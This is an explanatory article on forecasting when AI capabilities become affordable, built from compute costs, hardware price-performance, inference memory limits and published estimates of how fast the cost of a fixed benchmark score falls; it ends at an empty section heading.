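# Forecasting the Spread of AI Capabilities from Falling Compute Costs

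## What is being forecast, and the basic calculation

Forecasting from compute costs estimates when an AI capability that only a few organisations can afford today will become affordable to others. The forecaster starts with the current price of having an AI system do a particular job, say $20,000, and the smaller budget of a person, firm or state. AI of a given quality gets cheaper every year, so the forecaster measures how fast the price is falling, assumes it will keep falling at that rate, and calculates when it will reach the budget.

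A business might use such a date to plan a product. People who work on AI policy care about it because some capabilities are dangerous, and it matters how long only a few actors have them. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that the largest spenders usually reach a new capability first and that actors with less money can recreate it later, so governments should prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available.

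### Compute, tokens and tests

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an AI system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOPS, or FLOP/s, measures speed in operations per second. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats FLOP as a stock and FLOPS as a flow. A machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second runs at one petaFLOPS, and in a full day it does 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Cost forecasts use the total amount of work rather than the speed.

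In training, a program goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Language models process and produce text as short chunks called tokens. An average word is one or two tokens, according to *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), and sellers usually charge per million tokens.

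Two rules of thumb convert these quantities into FLOP. Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the rule used in *A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (2025). Training takes about three times as much, 6 FLOP per parameter per token, because the program must also calculate backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the training rule to a dozen small models, including Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba. That model has about 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 1,000-token answer from it takes about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, so training took as much compute as roughly a hundred billion such answers. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,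 Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about sixty times the training compute of Qwen3-8B.

Forecasters usually judge whether two systems have the same ability by comparing their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA, for example, has 448 multiple-choice questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that searching the web would not help much. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got 34% right, even with free use of the internet and half an hour or more to spend, while people who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the set, consists of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average. GPT-4, OpenAI's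 leading model of 2023, scored 39%.

Cheap models now score far higher than that, so GPQA Diamond is less useful for ranking the newest systems. Its age is an advantage for studying cost trends, because many models have reached the same scores at many different dates. Forecasters use "fixed capability level" to mean a set score on such a test, for example 75% on GPQA Diamond.

The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date. Many of them are closed, meaning that customers can pay by the token to send questions to the developer's servers but cannot get the model itself. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Someone who downloads a model pays only for inference, because someone else has already paid for the training.

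### From dollars to operations to performance

Pilz and colleagues divide the conversion of money into AI performance into two steps. Hardware price-performance is the amount of compute a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of compute. A better chip changes only price-performance, while a better training method or better training data changes only algorithmic efficiency. Some advances need suitable hardware and suitable models. Doing the arithmetic with fewer digits, for example, saves a great deal of money, but only on chips with circuits for it and with models that tolerate the rounding.

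Actors can use any such improvement in two ways. They can reach the same score for less money, which lets people reach it who could not afford to before. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Or they can spend the same amount and reach a higher score, which is the performance effect. A forecast of affordability holds the score fixed, so it covers only the access effect.

For inference it helps to split the chain a little further:

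cost per task = tokens per task × FLOP per token × dollars per FLOP × the seller's markup

Newer chips lower the dollars per FLOP. Changes in a model's design can lower the FLOP per token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the example of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which cuts the compute per token about 18-fold on any chip. Training a model to reason more briefly lowers the tokens per task. Competition between sellers lowers the markup, even without technical progress. Since the four terms multiply, their yearly improvements multiply too. If, in one year, chips became 1.3 times cheaper to use and new methods needed a third of the operations, a task would become 3.9 times cheaper.

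The last three terms make up the price per token, which sellers list. It can rise while the cost of a task falls, so a forecaster who looks only at price lists may wrongly conclude that AI is becoming more expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to get about 27% of the problems right. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The number of tokens fell by a factor of more than eight, but the cost fell by a factor of only about three because each token of the newer model was more expensive.

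### Three costs that are easy to confuse

"AI is getting cheaper" can mean that it costs less to run the same model on newer chips, to reach a given score with any model, or to train a model to that score. These costs fall at different rates, and applying the rate for one to another causes much confusion.

An unchanged model needs about the same number of operations per answer, even if its owner moves it every few years to the hardware that gives the best value. Its running cost therefore falls only as fast as the price of an operation, roughly 1.3× a year. For example, this is the right rate for a hospital that has approved one model and is not allowed to replace it.

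Most buyers don't care which model they use as long as it does the job, so the relevant cost for them is that of the cheapest model on the market that reaches the score. This cost falls much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked it for a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, the cheapest model that reached this score cost about $0.30 a question. Less than eighteen months later, a newer model did so for $0.0004. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports the threshold in the same research as 81.25%. The two figures agree if the 75% excludes what a model would score by guessing.

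The weak point of this measure is its assumption that equal scores mean equal ability. Developers often make small models by distillation, training them to imitate the output of a larger one. Epoch AI notes that such models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and seem to be more brittle elsewhere. Enough money to match the original model's score may therefore not be enough to match everything it could do.

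Training a model to a given score is a one-time expense, however many questions the model later answers. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell by a factor of at least 3.8 a year. For language models, they compare GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million for OpenAI to train in 2020, with the company Mosaic's claim two years later that it had matched GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Training cost determines who can build their own model. It matters most for capabilities that developers offer only through closed services or refuse to sell, because anyone who wants such a capability and can't steal a model that has it must train one.

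In all three cases, the ability is fixed and its cost changes. The cost of using the best available model, however, has been rising. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose by 3× to 18× a year, while the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year over the same period. A small firm can therefore find last year's best model affordable even as the current best becomes harder to afford. The best models cost more to run because newer models are larger and write much longer chains of reasoning before they answer.

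### When the price meets the budget

Let C be what the job costs now, B the budget, and r the annual reduction factor, the number of times cheaper the job becomes each year. After one year it costs C/r, after two years C/r², and after t years C/rᵗ. It becomes affordable when C/rᵗ has come down to B, that is, when rᵗ = C/B. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the waiting time:

years to affordability = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

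For a job that costs $20,000 and a budget of $200, C/B is 100 and its natural logarithm is 4.61. With r = 10, ln(r) is 2.30, so the wait is two years. Epoch AI does the same calculation without logarithms for a hypothetical AI that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. At the fastest decline Epoch thinks plausible, the price would be $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Other values of r give very different waits, as the table shows for budgets of $200 and $20.

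| Annual reduction factor | Years until $20,000 becomes $200 | Years until $20,000 becomes $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (roughly hardware alone) | 17.6 | 26.3 |
| 5× | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 13× | 1.8 | 2.7 |

The values 5× and 10× are the ends of the range Gundlach and colleagues report for a fixed score, and 13× is Roodman and Bye's average. Counting from December 2026, a forecaster who uses 13× expects the $200 job in autumn 2028, while one who uses 1.3× expects it in mid-2044.

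The forecast date depends more on r than on the other two numbers. A tenfold error in the budget moves the date by one year at 10× and by about eleven months at 13×. Such an error is serious only when the decline is slow. At 1.3×, it moves the date by nearly nine years. Small differences in r also matter most when the decline is slow. Going from 10× to 13× brings the date forward by about ten weeks, while going from 1.3× to 1.43× brings it forward by more than four and a half years.

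People often state these rates as percentages, which are easy to confuse. If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, r is 1.3, but if the same compute costs 30% less each year, r is 1/0.7, or 1.43. Gundlach and colleagues take their hardware figure from an Epoch AI estimate, whose title describes performance per dollar improving by about 30% a year, and then use it as a 30% fall in cost. Quarterly rates also need converting to annual ones. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, gives the decline as 47% a quarter, which leaves 53% of the price after three months and 0.53⁴, or about 8%, after a year, which is a 13-fold fall.

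The formula also assumes that r and B are constant, but both can change. A growing budget is easy to include. If the budget doubles every year while the price falls 5×, the gap shrinks by a factor of ten each year and the wait drops from 2.9 years to 2.0. A changing r is harder to include. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75× a year at first and 4.7× a year two years later. If r stayed constant, the $200 job would be about one year away at the first rate and three years away at the second.

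Even a forecast with the right r predicts only what happens if things carry on as they have. Someone who has watched a neighbour drive to work every day for a year can predict tomorrow's arrival to within a few minutes, but not how late she would be if the council closed a bridge on her route for the first time. Similarly, a trend measured without a cap on compute or a ban on chip exports can't be used on its own to predict the effect of introducing one.

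## The price of a unit of compute

Forecasters calculate the price of a single operation by dividing the cost of owning or renting a chip by the number of operations it performs, because operations aren't sold individually. The 1.3× annual figure for hardware comes from tracking that price over time.

### From a chip to dollars per operation

Most AI runs on GPUs, chips that companies first developed for computer graphics and that do many calculations at once. The simplest measure of their value is top speed divided by purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts this in FLOP/s per inflation-adjusted dollar. The cost of an operation also depends on how long the chip lasts, how busy it is, and what it costs to house and power:

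dollars per operation = (chip + hosting + electricity) / (peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds of working life)

Utilisation is a chip's average speed over its life as a share of its peak speed. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data or for other chips, and sit idle when no customer is using them.

One example is the H100 from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips. It dates from 2022, but many companies still rent it out and its prices are well documented. Its peak speed is just under 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI puts its price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The buyer also needs servers, a network, a building and a power supply. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, gives a rough idea of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that it has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, cost $35 billion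 and has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts. That is $50,000 and about 1,600 watts per H100-equivalent. The site uses Amazon's own chips, so the figures for H100s would differ somewhat.

Four years is a reasonable working life for the chip. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The estimate also assumes 40% utilisation and an electricity price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity then costs about $4,500 over the four years, which brings the total to $54,500. In four years, or 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds, the chip does about 5 × 10²² operations, so 10¹⁸ operations cost about $1.08. At that price, the compute for training Qwen3-8B costs about $1.8 million.

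Dividing the price of the chip alone by its peak output would have given 21 cents, about a fifth of the full cost. The full cost depends most on utilisation and lifetime. Halving utilisation doubles the cost, and halving lifetime nearly doubles it. Electricity is about 8% of the total, and its share should stay about the same, since Epoch finds that compute per watt and compute per dollar have improved at similar rates.

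Spread over four years, $54,500 is $1.55 an hour. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, lists the H100 at $2.00 an hour. At that price and 40% utilisation, 10¹⁸ operations cost $1.39. The 45 cents an hour above $1.55 has to cover staff, interest, profit and the hours when nobody rents the chip. If customers rent it for only 80% of the hours, the owner's cost per rented hour is already about $1.90.

### How fast the price has fallen

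The 1.3× figure comes from Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. For this estimate, Epoch AI took the price of an Nvidia server with eight GPUs at each GPU's release, divided it by eight and adjusted it for inflation. The price therefore includes the server and the links between its chips, but not the building or the electricity.

An older study by Epoch AI, *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), covered 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, while that of the GPUs machine-learning researchers typically used doubled every 2.07 years. The common statement that a dollar buys twice as much compute every two years comes from the second figure. The study's comparison table also lists earlier estimates of the doubling time, which range from 2.3 years for ordinary processors to 4.4 years.

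Epoch's newest estimate is that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch divided the combined performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, for 24 kinds of chip.

| Estimate | Sample | Gain per year | Years until an operation costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | All 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32% | 8.3 |
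| Epoch AI, 2022 | GPUs typical of machine-learning research | 40% | 6.9 |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs, with servers | 30% | 8.8 |
| Epoch AI, newest | Chips bought in 2023–2025, weighted by spending | 49% | 5.8 |

The 49% is probably too high for most buyers. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Epoch values these at what the two companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outsider would pay. The period is also short, and most of the gains came late. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation after the H100. A forecaster would have expected a tenfold fall in price to take 40 years if they had fitted a trend to the first half of the data, but just over three years if they had fitted it to the second half.

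Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. Without the adjustment, the 49% becomes 45%, which is the rate to use for a budget fixed in nominal dollars.

### Gains from shorter numbers

Part of the past improvement came from doing arithmetic with less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the operations a chip can do per second. The H100, for example, is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the $1.08 above falls to 54 cents for a model that still works well despite the rounding.

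The number formats commonly used for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, each of which roughly doubles speed, so the total gain is about eightfold. Spread over ten years, that gain adds 23% a year to a trend, but it ends when formats stop shrinking. A trend of 1.6× a year that included it would then drop to 1.3×. According to Epoch's overview, there is little or no room for shorter formats, so a forecaster should remove this gain before extending the trend.

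Some published estimates already account for number format. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman) found that speed per chip, not per dollar, rose 36% a year at a constant 16 bits. Shorter formats and tensor cores, which are circuits built for the matrix multiplication that AI relies on, brought further gains. Epoch's 49% estimate multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as faster.

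### Why operations are a poor guide to the cost of running a model

To write one token, a chip has to read every parameter the model uses for it from memory. With 16-bit numbers, the 8 billion parameters of Qwen3-8B take up 16 gigabytes. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so one pass takes 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for the token takes only 0.016 milliseconds at peak speed, so a chip serving one user spends about 300 times as long reading as the arithmetic needs. It writes at most about 210 tokens a second, which at $2.00 an hour comes to at least $2.65 per million tokens. An estimate based only on the price of the arithmetic, at 40% utilisation, would be 2 cents per million.

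Operators narrow this gap by batching, which means reading the parameters once and using them to write a token for each of many users. About 300 users at a time would keep the H100's arithmetic circuits busy. But the chip also has to store its intermediate results for every earlier token of each conversation, known as the key-value cache. For Qwen3-8B, a conversation of 32,000 tokens takes up nearly 5 gigabytes. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, of which 64 are left after the parameters, so it has room for thirteen such conversations. It must read their caches for every new token too, and the cost comes out at about $1 per million tokens, still more than forty times the estimate from operations alone. (Reading a prompt is much cheaper per token, since the chip can process many of its tokens together.)

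Larger models don't fit on one chip, so operators split them across several. The chips then have to exchange results for every token, which makes the speed of the links between them another limit. The cost of a token on the same chip also varies widely with how fast each user receives tokens. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, measured Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, running the 744-billion-parameter model GLM 5.3. A million tokens cost $0.04 when each user received 152 tokens a second and $0.18 at 274 tokens a second.

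Agents, systems that work through a task in many steps, make memory even more important, because each step adds to a long record that the model has to keep available. In a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, eight Blackwell chips served 512 coding sessions at a time for eight hours. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that adding shared storage for the caches raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the work of processing context repeated calculations from earlier in the session. WEKA sells such storage, so it had reason to choose a case where storage helps a lot, but a change in operations per dollar could not explain the result.

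### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 to account for these limits. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the index's fixed workload in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. A chip's score depends on how many such requests it can serve at once.

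For long-context inference, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, though it does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations a second. Based on Epoch's price data, a GB300 costs about $42,000, or 1.6 times as much as an H100. A dollar spent on GB300s therefore buys about 15 times as much long-context inference, but only about 1.5 times as many 8-bit operations. The links between chips account for part of this difference. Nexithon Technologies reports that connecting Blackwell chips in groups of 72 gives each about 1.9 times the capacity it has in a group of eight.

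The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but 141 gigabytes of faster memory instead of 80. The GB300's advantage is 25-fold over the H100 and 8-fold over the H200, so the H200 must have about three times the H100's capacity. This gain comes from memory alone, and it is larger than the increase in memory size because a model's parameters take up the same space on both chips. If they fill 60 gigabytes, the H100 has 20 left for conversations and the H200 has 81.

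Li then applied the index to all AI chips sold to date. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) reports that capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) grew 4.6-fold (90% range: 4.2 to 5.1) between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the inference capacity but only half of the peak compute.

The 4.6× figure is growth in the world's total stock of chips, and much of it came from buying more chips, so it is not an annual reduction factor. The ratio of the two figures is more useful to a forecaster. Capacity per unit of peak compute rose about 1.8-fold in a year, a gain that a trend in operations per dollar leaves out. That gain may not last. Epoch expects slower growth, and its model estimates a gain of about 2.2× per chip from Nvidia's GB300 to its next chip, the VR200, compared with 8×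 from the H200 to the GB300. The index also describes what the hardware could do with good software. When Epoch checked it against the model Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput.

### When prices rise

Compute can get cheaper even as chips get more expensive. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much at launch as its 2016 P100, but it does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A higher rental price for the same chip, however, makes compute more expensive. If the H100's rental price rose from $2.00 to $2.60 an hour, every operation on it would cost 30% more, even if engineers had just finished a much better chip.

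Rents depend on demand as well as on what the hardware costs. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found in May that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. In such a market, owners of better chips can keep much of the gain. GMI Cloud's 2026 price list is consistent with this:

| Chip | Rent per hour | Tokens per second, 70-billion-parameter model | Rent per million tokens |
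|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.00 | 120–160 | about $4.00 |
| H200 | $2.60 | 150–200 | about $4.10 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $4.00 | 250–320 (estimate) | about $3.90 |

The Blackwell chip is twice as fast and costs twice as much to rent, so a customer with a model of this size saves almost nothing by switching. Switching can save money with larger models. GMI gives the example of a 200-billion-parameter model that might need only a fifth as many GB200s as H100s, which would make the GB200s 20% cheaper overall, even at $8.00 an hour each. One company's list isn't enough to tell whether rents rose or fell during 2026, but it shows that a renter's costs need not follow the performance per dollar of new chips.

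Memory has also become scarce. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, found that high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. At that share, a 30% increase in the price of memory raises component costs by 19%. The companies that make this memory also supply phone, car and game console makers, and according to Epoch's overview, demand for AI chips drove up prices in all these industries in 2025. Higher memory prices also affect people who want to run models at home, since PCs and graphics cards need memory too.

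The effect of a price rise on a forecast depends on what the forecaster is tracking. When costs fall 1.3× a year, a 30% rise in rents cancels a year of progress, so the hospital that must keep its approved model would reach any given cost a year later. A buyer who can switch to whichever model is cheapest, and whose costs fall 10× a year, would lose about six weeks, because hardware accounts for only part of that decline. Even if hardware stopped getting cheaper, this buyer's costs would still fall 7.7× a year, and the wait for a hundredfold fall would grow from 2.0 years to about 2.3.

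## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Published estimates of how fast the price of a fixed capability level falls range from less than 2× to 900× a year. The estimates use much the same public data on prices and test scores, but differ in their definition of price, the models they include and the years they cover.

### Following one score over time

The most direct method is to choose a benchmark score, find the price of the cheapest model that had reached it by each date, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that price. A price that falls by the same factor every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope of the line gives that factor.

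Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025), in Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, published the data behind their estimates, so anyone can repeat these steps. One of their levels is GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, which is 33% in their data. Six models in turn were the cheapest to reach it:

| Model | Release | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
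| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33% | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50% | $15.00 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36% | $6.00 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33% | $0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39% | $0.13 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell 312-fold in 21 months. Comparing only the first and last prices gives a rate of 27× a year. A line fitted through all six points drops from $53 to $0.08, or 40× a year, which is the rate Cottier and colleagues report. The two rates differ because the price fell unevenly. Most of the fall came in less than eleven weeks in early 2024, when the price went from $6.00 to $0.13.

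This level is also not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and on a test of 198 questions, luck alone can easily move a score by three points.

Cottier and colleagues repeated the exercise for several performance levels on six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MMLU (general knowledge), two sets of maths problems, HumanEval (programming) and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Prices fell by 9× to 900× a year. The slowest decline was in the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, which fell from $2.00 to $0.07 per million tokens in 19 months. The fastest was in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, and that estimate rests on four models released within seven months. Without the last of them, Microsoft's Phi 4, the rate would be about 30× instead of 900×. Cottier and colleagues doubted that the fastest declines would last.

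### From price per token to cost per task

Price per token is a poor measure for comparing old and new models because the number of tokens in an answer has changed so much. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 500 tokens to answer a question, while a reasoning model costs $2 per million and uses 10,000. The price per token has fallen fivefold, but the price of the answer has risen from half a cent to two cents.

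Cost per task avoids this problem because it includes the number of tokens. Forecasters count input and output tokens separately because sellers charge more for output. A task with 20,000 input tokens at $1 per million and 5,000 output tokens at $6 per million costs five cents, two for input and three for output.

If the model often fails and the buyer can tell when it has succeeded, the cost per success is more useful. An attempt that costs 10 cents and works a quarter of the time costs 40 cents per success on average. Erol and colleagues (2025) tracked this quantity, which they called "cost-of-pass", and found that it fell 24.5× a year on one maths benchmark and 3.2× on another, according to Gundlach and colleagues. None of these measures includes the time a person spends checking the answers.

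Gundlach and colleagues based their own estimates on the cost of running a whole benchmark. They collected archived token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and tracks their prices. For each model, they multiplied the lowest price any provider offered by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's tests. They did this for GPQA Diamond, a mock version of AIME (an American maths competition for school students) and SWE-bench Verified, in which models have to fix real bugs in software projects.

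They then fitted one equation to models with many different scores:

log(cost of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time in years + error

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger improvement than going from 50% to 55%. β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs, and β₂ measures how the cost of the same score changes over a year. The annual reduction factor is e raised to the power −β₂, so a β₂ of −1.67 means that costs fall 5.3×. For their main results, Gundlach and colleagues dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price:

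| Benchmark | Data points | Annual reduction factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7× | 0.68× to 32× |

A factor below 1 means that the cost is rising. The SWE-bench data are compatible with costs that rise by almost half every year and with costs that fall 32-fold. This is a serious gap in the evidence, since fixing bugs is closer to paid work than answering exam questions is. Even on GPQA Diamond, a hundredfold fall would take between 1.9 and 5.1 years, depending on where in the interval the true rate lies.

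The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the equation treats each price as independent even though some models appear several times at different prices. Gundlach and colleagues also left out price increases, which they attributed mostly to cheap providers dropping old models. When they included models that scored lower and cost more than earlier ones, the rates fell to 3.8×, 7.0× and 1.6×.

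*The plunging price of thought*, by Roodman and Luke Emberson, again tracks the cheapest way to reach each score, but it measures cost per question and compares reasoning settings and token budgets as well as models. The settings matter because a new model on its lowest reasoning setting may match an old record for a fraction of the new model's usual cost. The data begin in 2023 and cover five benchmarks, which Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists as the mock AIME, FrontierMath, GPQA Diamond, chess puzzles and a set of puzzles based on unfamiliar games.

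Their estimate that the cost falls 13× a year, or 47% a quarter, is an average. The cost fell 7× to 10× a year on the game puzzles and 16× to 19× on maths.

### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Luna

In Roodman and Bye's GPQA Diamond example, the cost of a question fell from $0.30 with OpenAI's o3 to $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna. This 725-fold fall took less than eighteen months, which is a rate of more than 80× a year, far faster than the trend's average of 13×.

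Part of the fall came from a price cut. Luna went on sale in July 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Three weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI announced a cut. *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna* lists the new prices as $0.20 and $1.20. At the old output price, $0.0004 would buy at most 66 tokens, which is very little for a hard science question, compared with about 330 at the new price. The estimate therefore almost certainly uses the new price. At the old price, the same answer would have cost $0.002, and the fall would have been 145-fold.

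Even 330 tokens is only a few paragraphs, so Luna must have reached the score with little written reasoning. Comparing token prices would miss that saving.

The starting date is also uncertain. Roodman and Bye date OpenAI's release of o3 to January 31, 2025, but Epoch AI elsewhere lists April 16. January 31 was the release date of a smaller model, o3-mini. If the $0.30 price was first available in April, the rate rises from about 80× a year to about 170×. Such a short interval between two models is a weak basis for an annual rate.

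### Averaging over the whole market

Economists have long had a similar problem with computers, which improve every year while their prices stay much the same. A matched-model index tracks only products that are on sale in two consecutive months, so it misses the gain when a better product arrives at an old price. A hedonic index estimates how much buyers pay for quality and uses that to calculate how the price of constant quality has changed.

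Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built both kinds of index from about 21,000 posted prices. To measure quality, Zhu combined scores on 64 benchmarks into one capability number for each model and fitted this equation:

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect + error

The month effects show how the price of a given capability changes over time. Zhu reports the results in log points, which are differences between natural logarithms. A fall of 0.51 log points means the price is divided by e^0.51, or 1.67, a 40% reduction.

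From January 2025 to July 2026, the hedonic index fell 1.7× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.1× to 2.4× (0.51 log points, with an interval of 0.11 to 0.89). The matched-model index fell only 1.07× a year (0.07 log points), because sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale and instead release better models at similar prices. The average posted price rose slightly, so the whole quality-adjusted decline came from better models.

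The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall between January and July 2026.

These figures come from the revised version of Zhu's paper. The first version gave 0.73 log points for the hedonic index and 0.10 for matched models, and reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Zhu then dropped August 2026, the last month in that version, after finding that it mostly reflected a change in the source of the prices.

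The revision also withdraws the result for completed tasks. Artificial Analysis had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume it was the same in earlier months. Depending on the method, the estimated cost per task rose by as much as 0.79 log points a year or fell by 0.48, and every interval includes zero. Zhu's data can't show whether tasks became cheaper, and they can't test Roodman and Emberson's 13× trend because they cover only 14 of the 87 models used to estimate it.

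### Why the estimates disagree

| Study | What the researchers priced | Period | Annual reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | A token from the cheapest model at a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9× to 900× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run, on models that no earlier one beat on score and price | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5× to 12× |
| Roodman and Emberson | A question, by the cheapest route to a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13× (7× to 19× by type of test) |
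| Zhu, hedonic | A token at constant capability, averaged over the market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7× |
| Zhu, matched models | A token from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07× |

Token prices exaggerate the fall in the price of a task when new models write longer answers, which Gundlach and colleagues give as one reason their rates are lower than those of Cottier and colleagues. They understate the fall when a new model needs fewer tokens, as Luna did.

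Gundlach and colleagues also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark, and their data start later. The starting date matters a lot in the GPT-4 example. Claude 3 Haiku brought the price down from $6.00 to $0.50 in March 2024, a month before their data begin. Data starting in May 2024, with Gemini 1.5 Flash at $0.13, would show almost no further decline by the end of that year.

The gap between Zhu's 1.7× and 13× is harder to explain. Zhu's index gives equal weight to every listing, including models that hardly anyone uses. For 56 models, Zhu also had 2025 usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many AI providers. The quality-adjusted price of these models fell 7× a year with equal weights and about 22× when weighted by use. The second figure could be anything from 5.5× to 58×, but popular models got cheaper much faster than the average listing.

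The gap still remains when only the cheapest listings are counted. Zhu tracked the lowest token price among models better than the median model of January 2025, and it fell just 1.6× a year. Among models above the 75th percentile, it fell 2.3× a year.

Prices seem to fall much faster for higher levels of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31× a year, while that of the lowest range fell only 1.7×, close to Zhu's result for the median. Models that meet a low threshold were already very cheap by 2025, which left less room for further cuts. Several in Cottier and colleagues' data cost around ten cents per million tokens in late 2024. Roodman and Emberson include scores that were new and expensive, so the price could still fall a long way.

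### Inflated scores and subsidised prices

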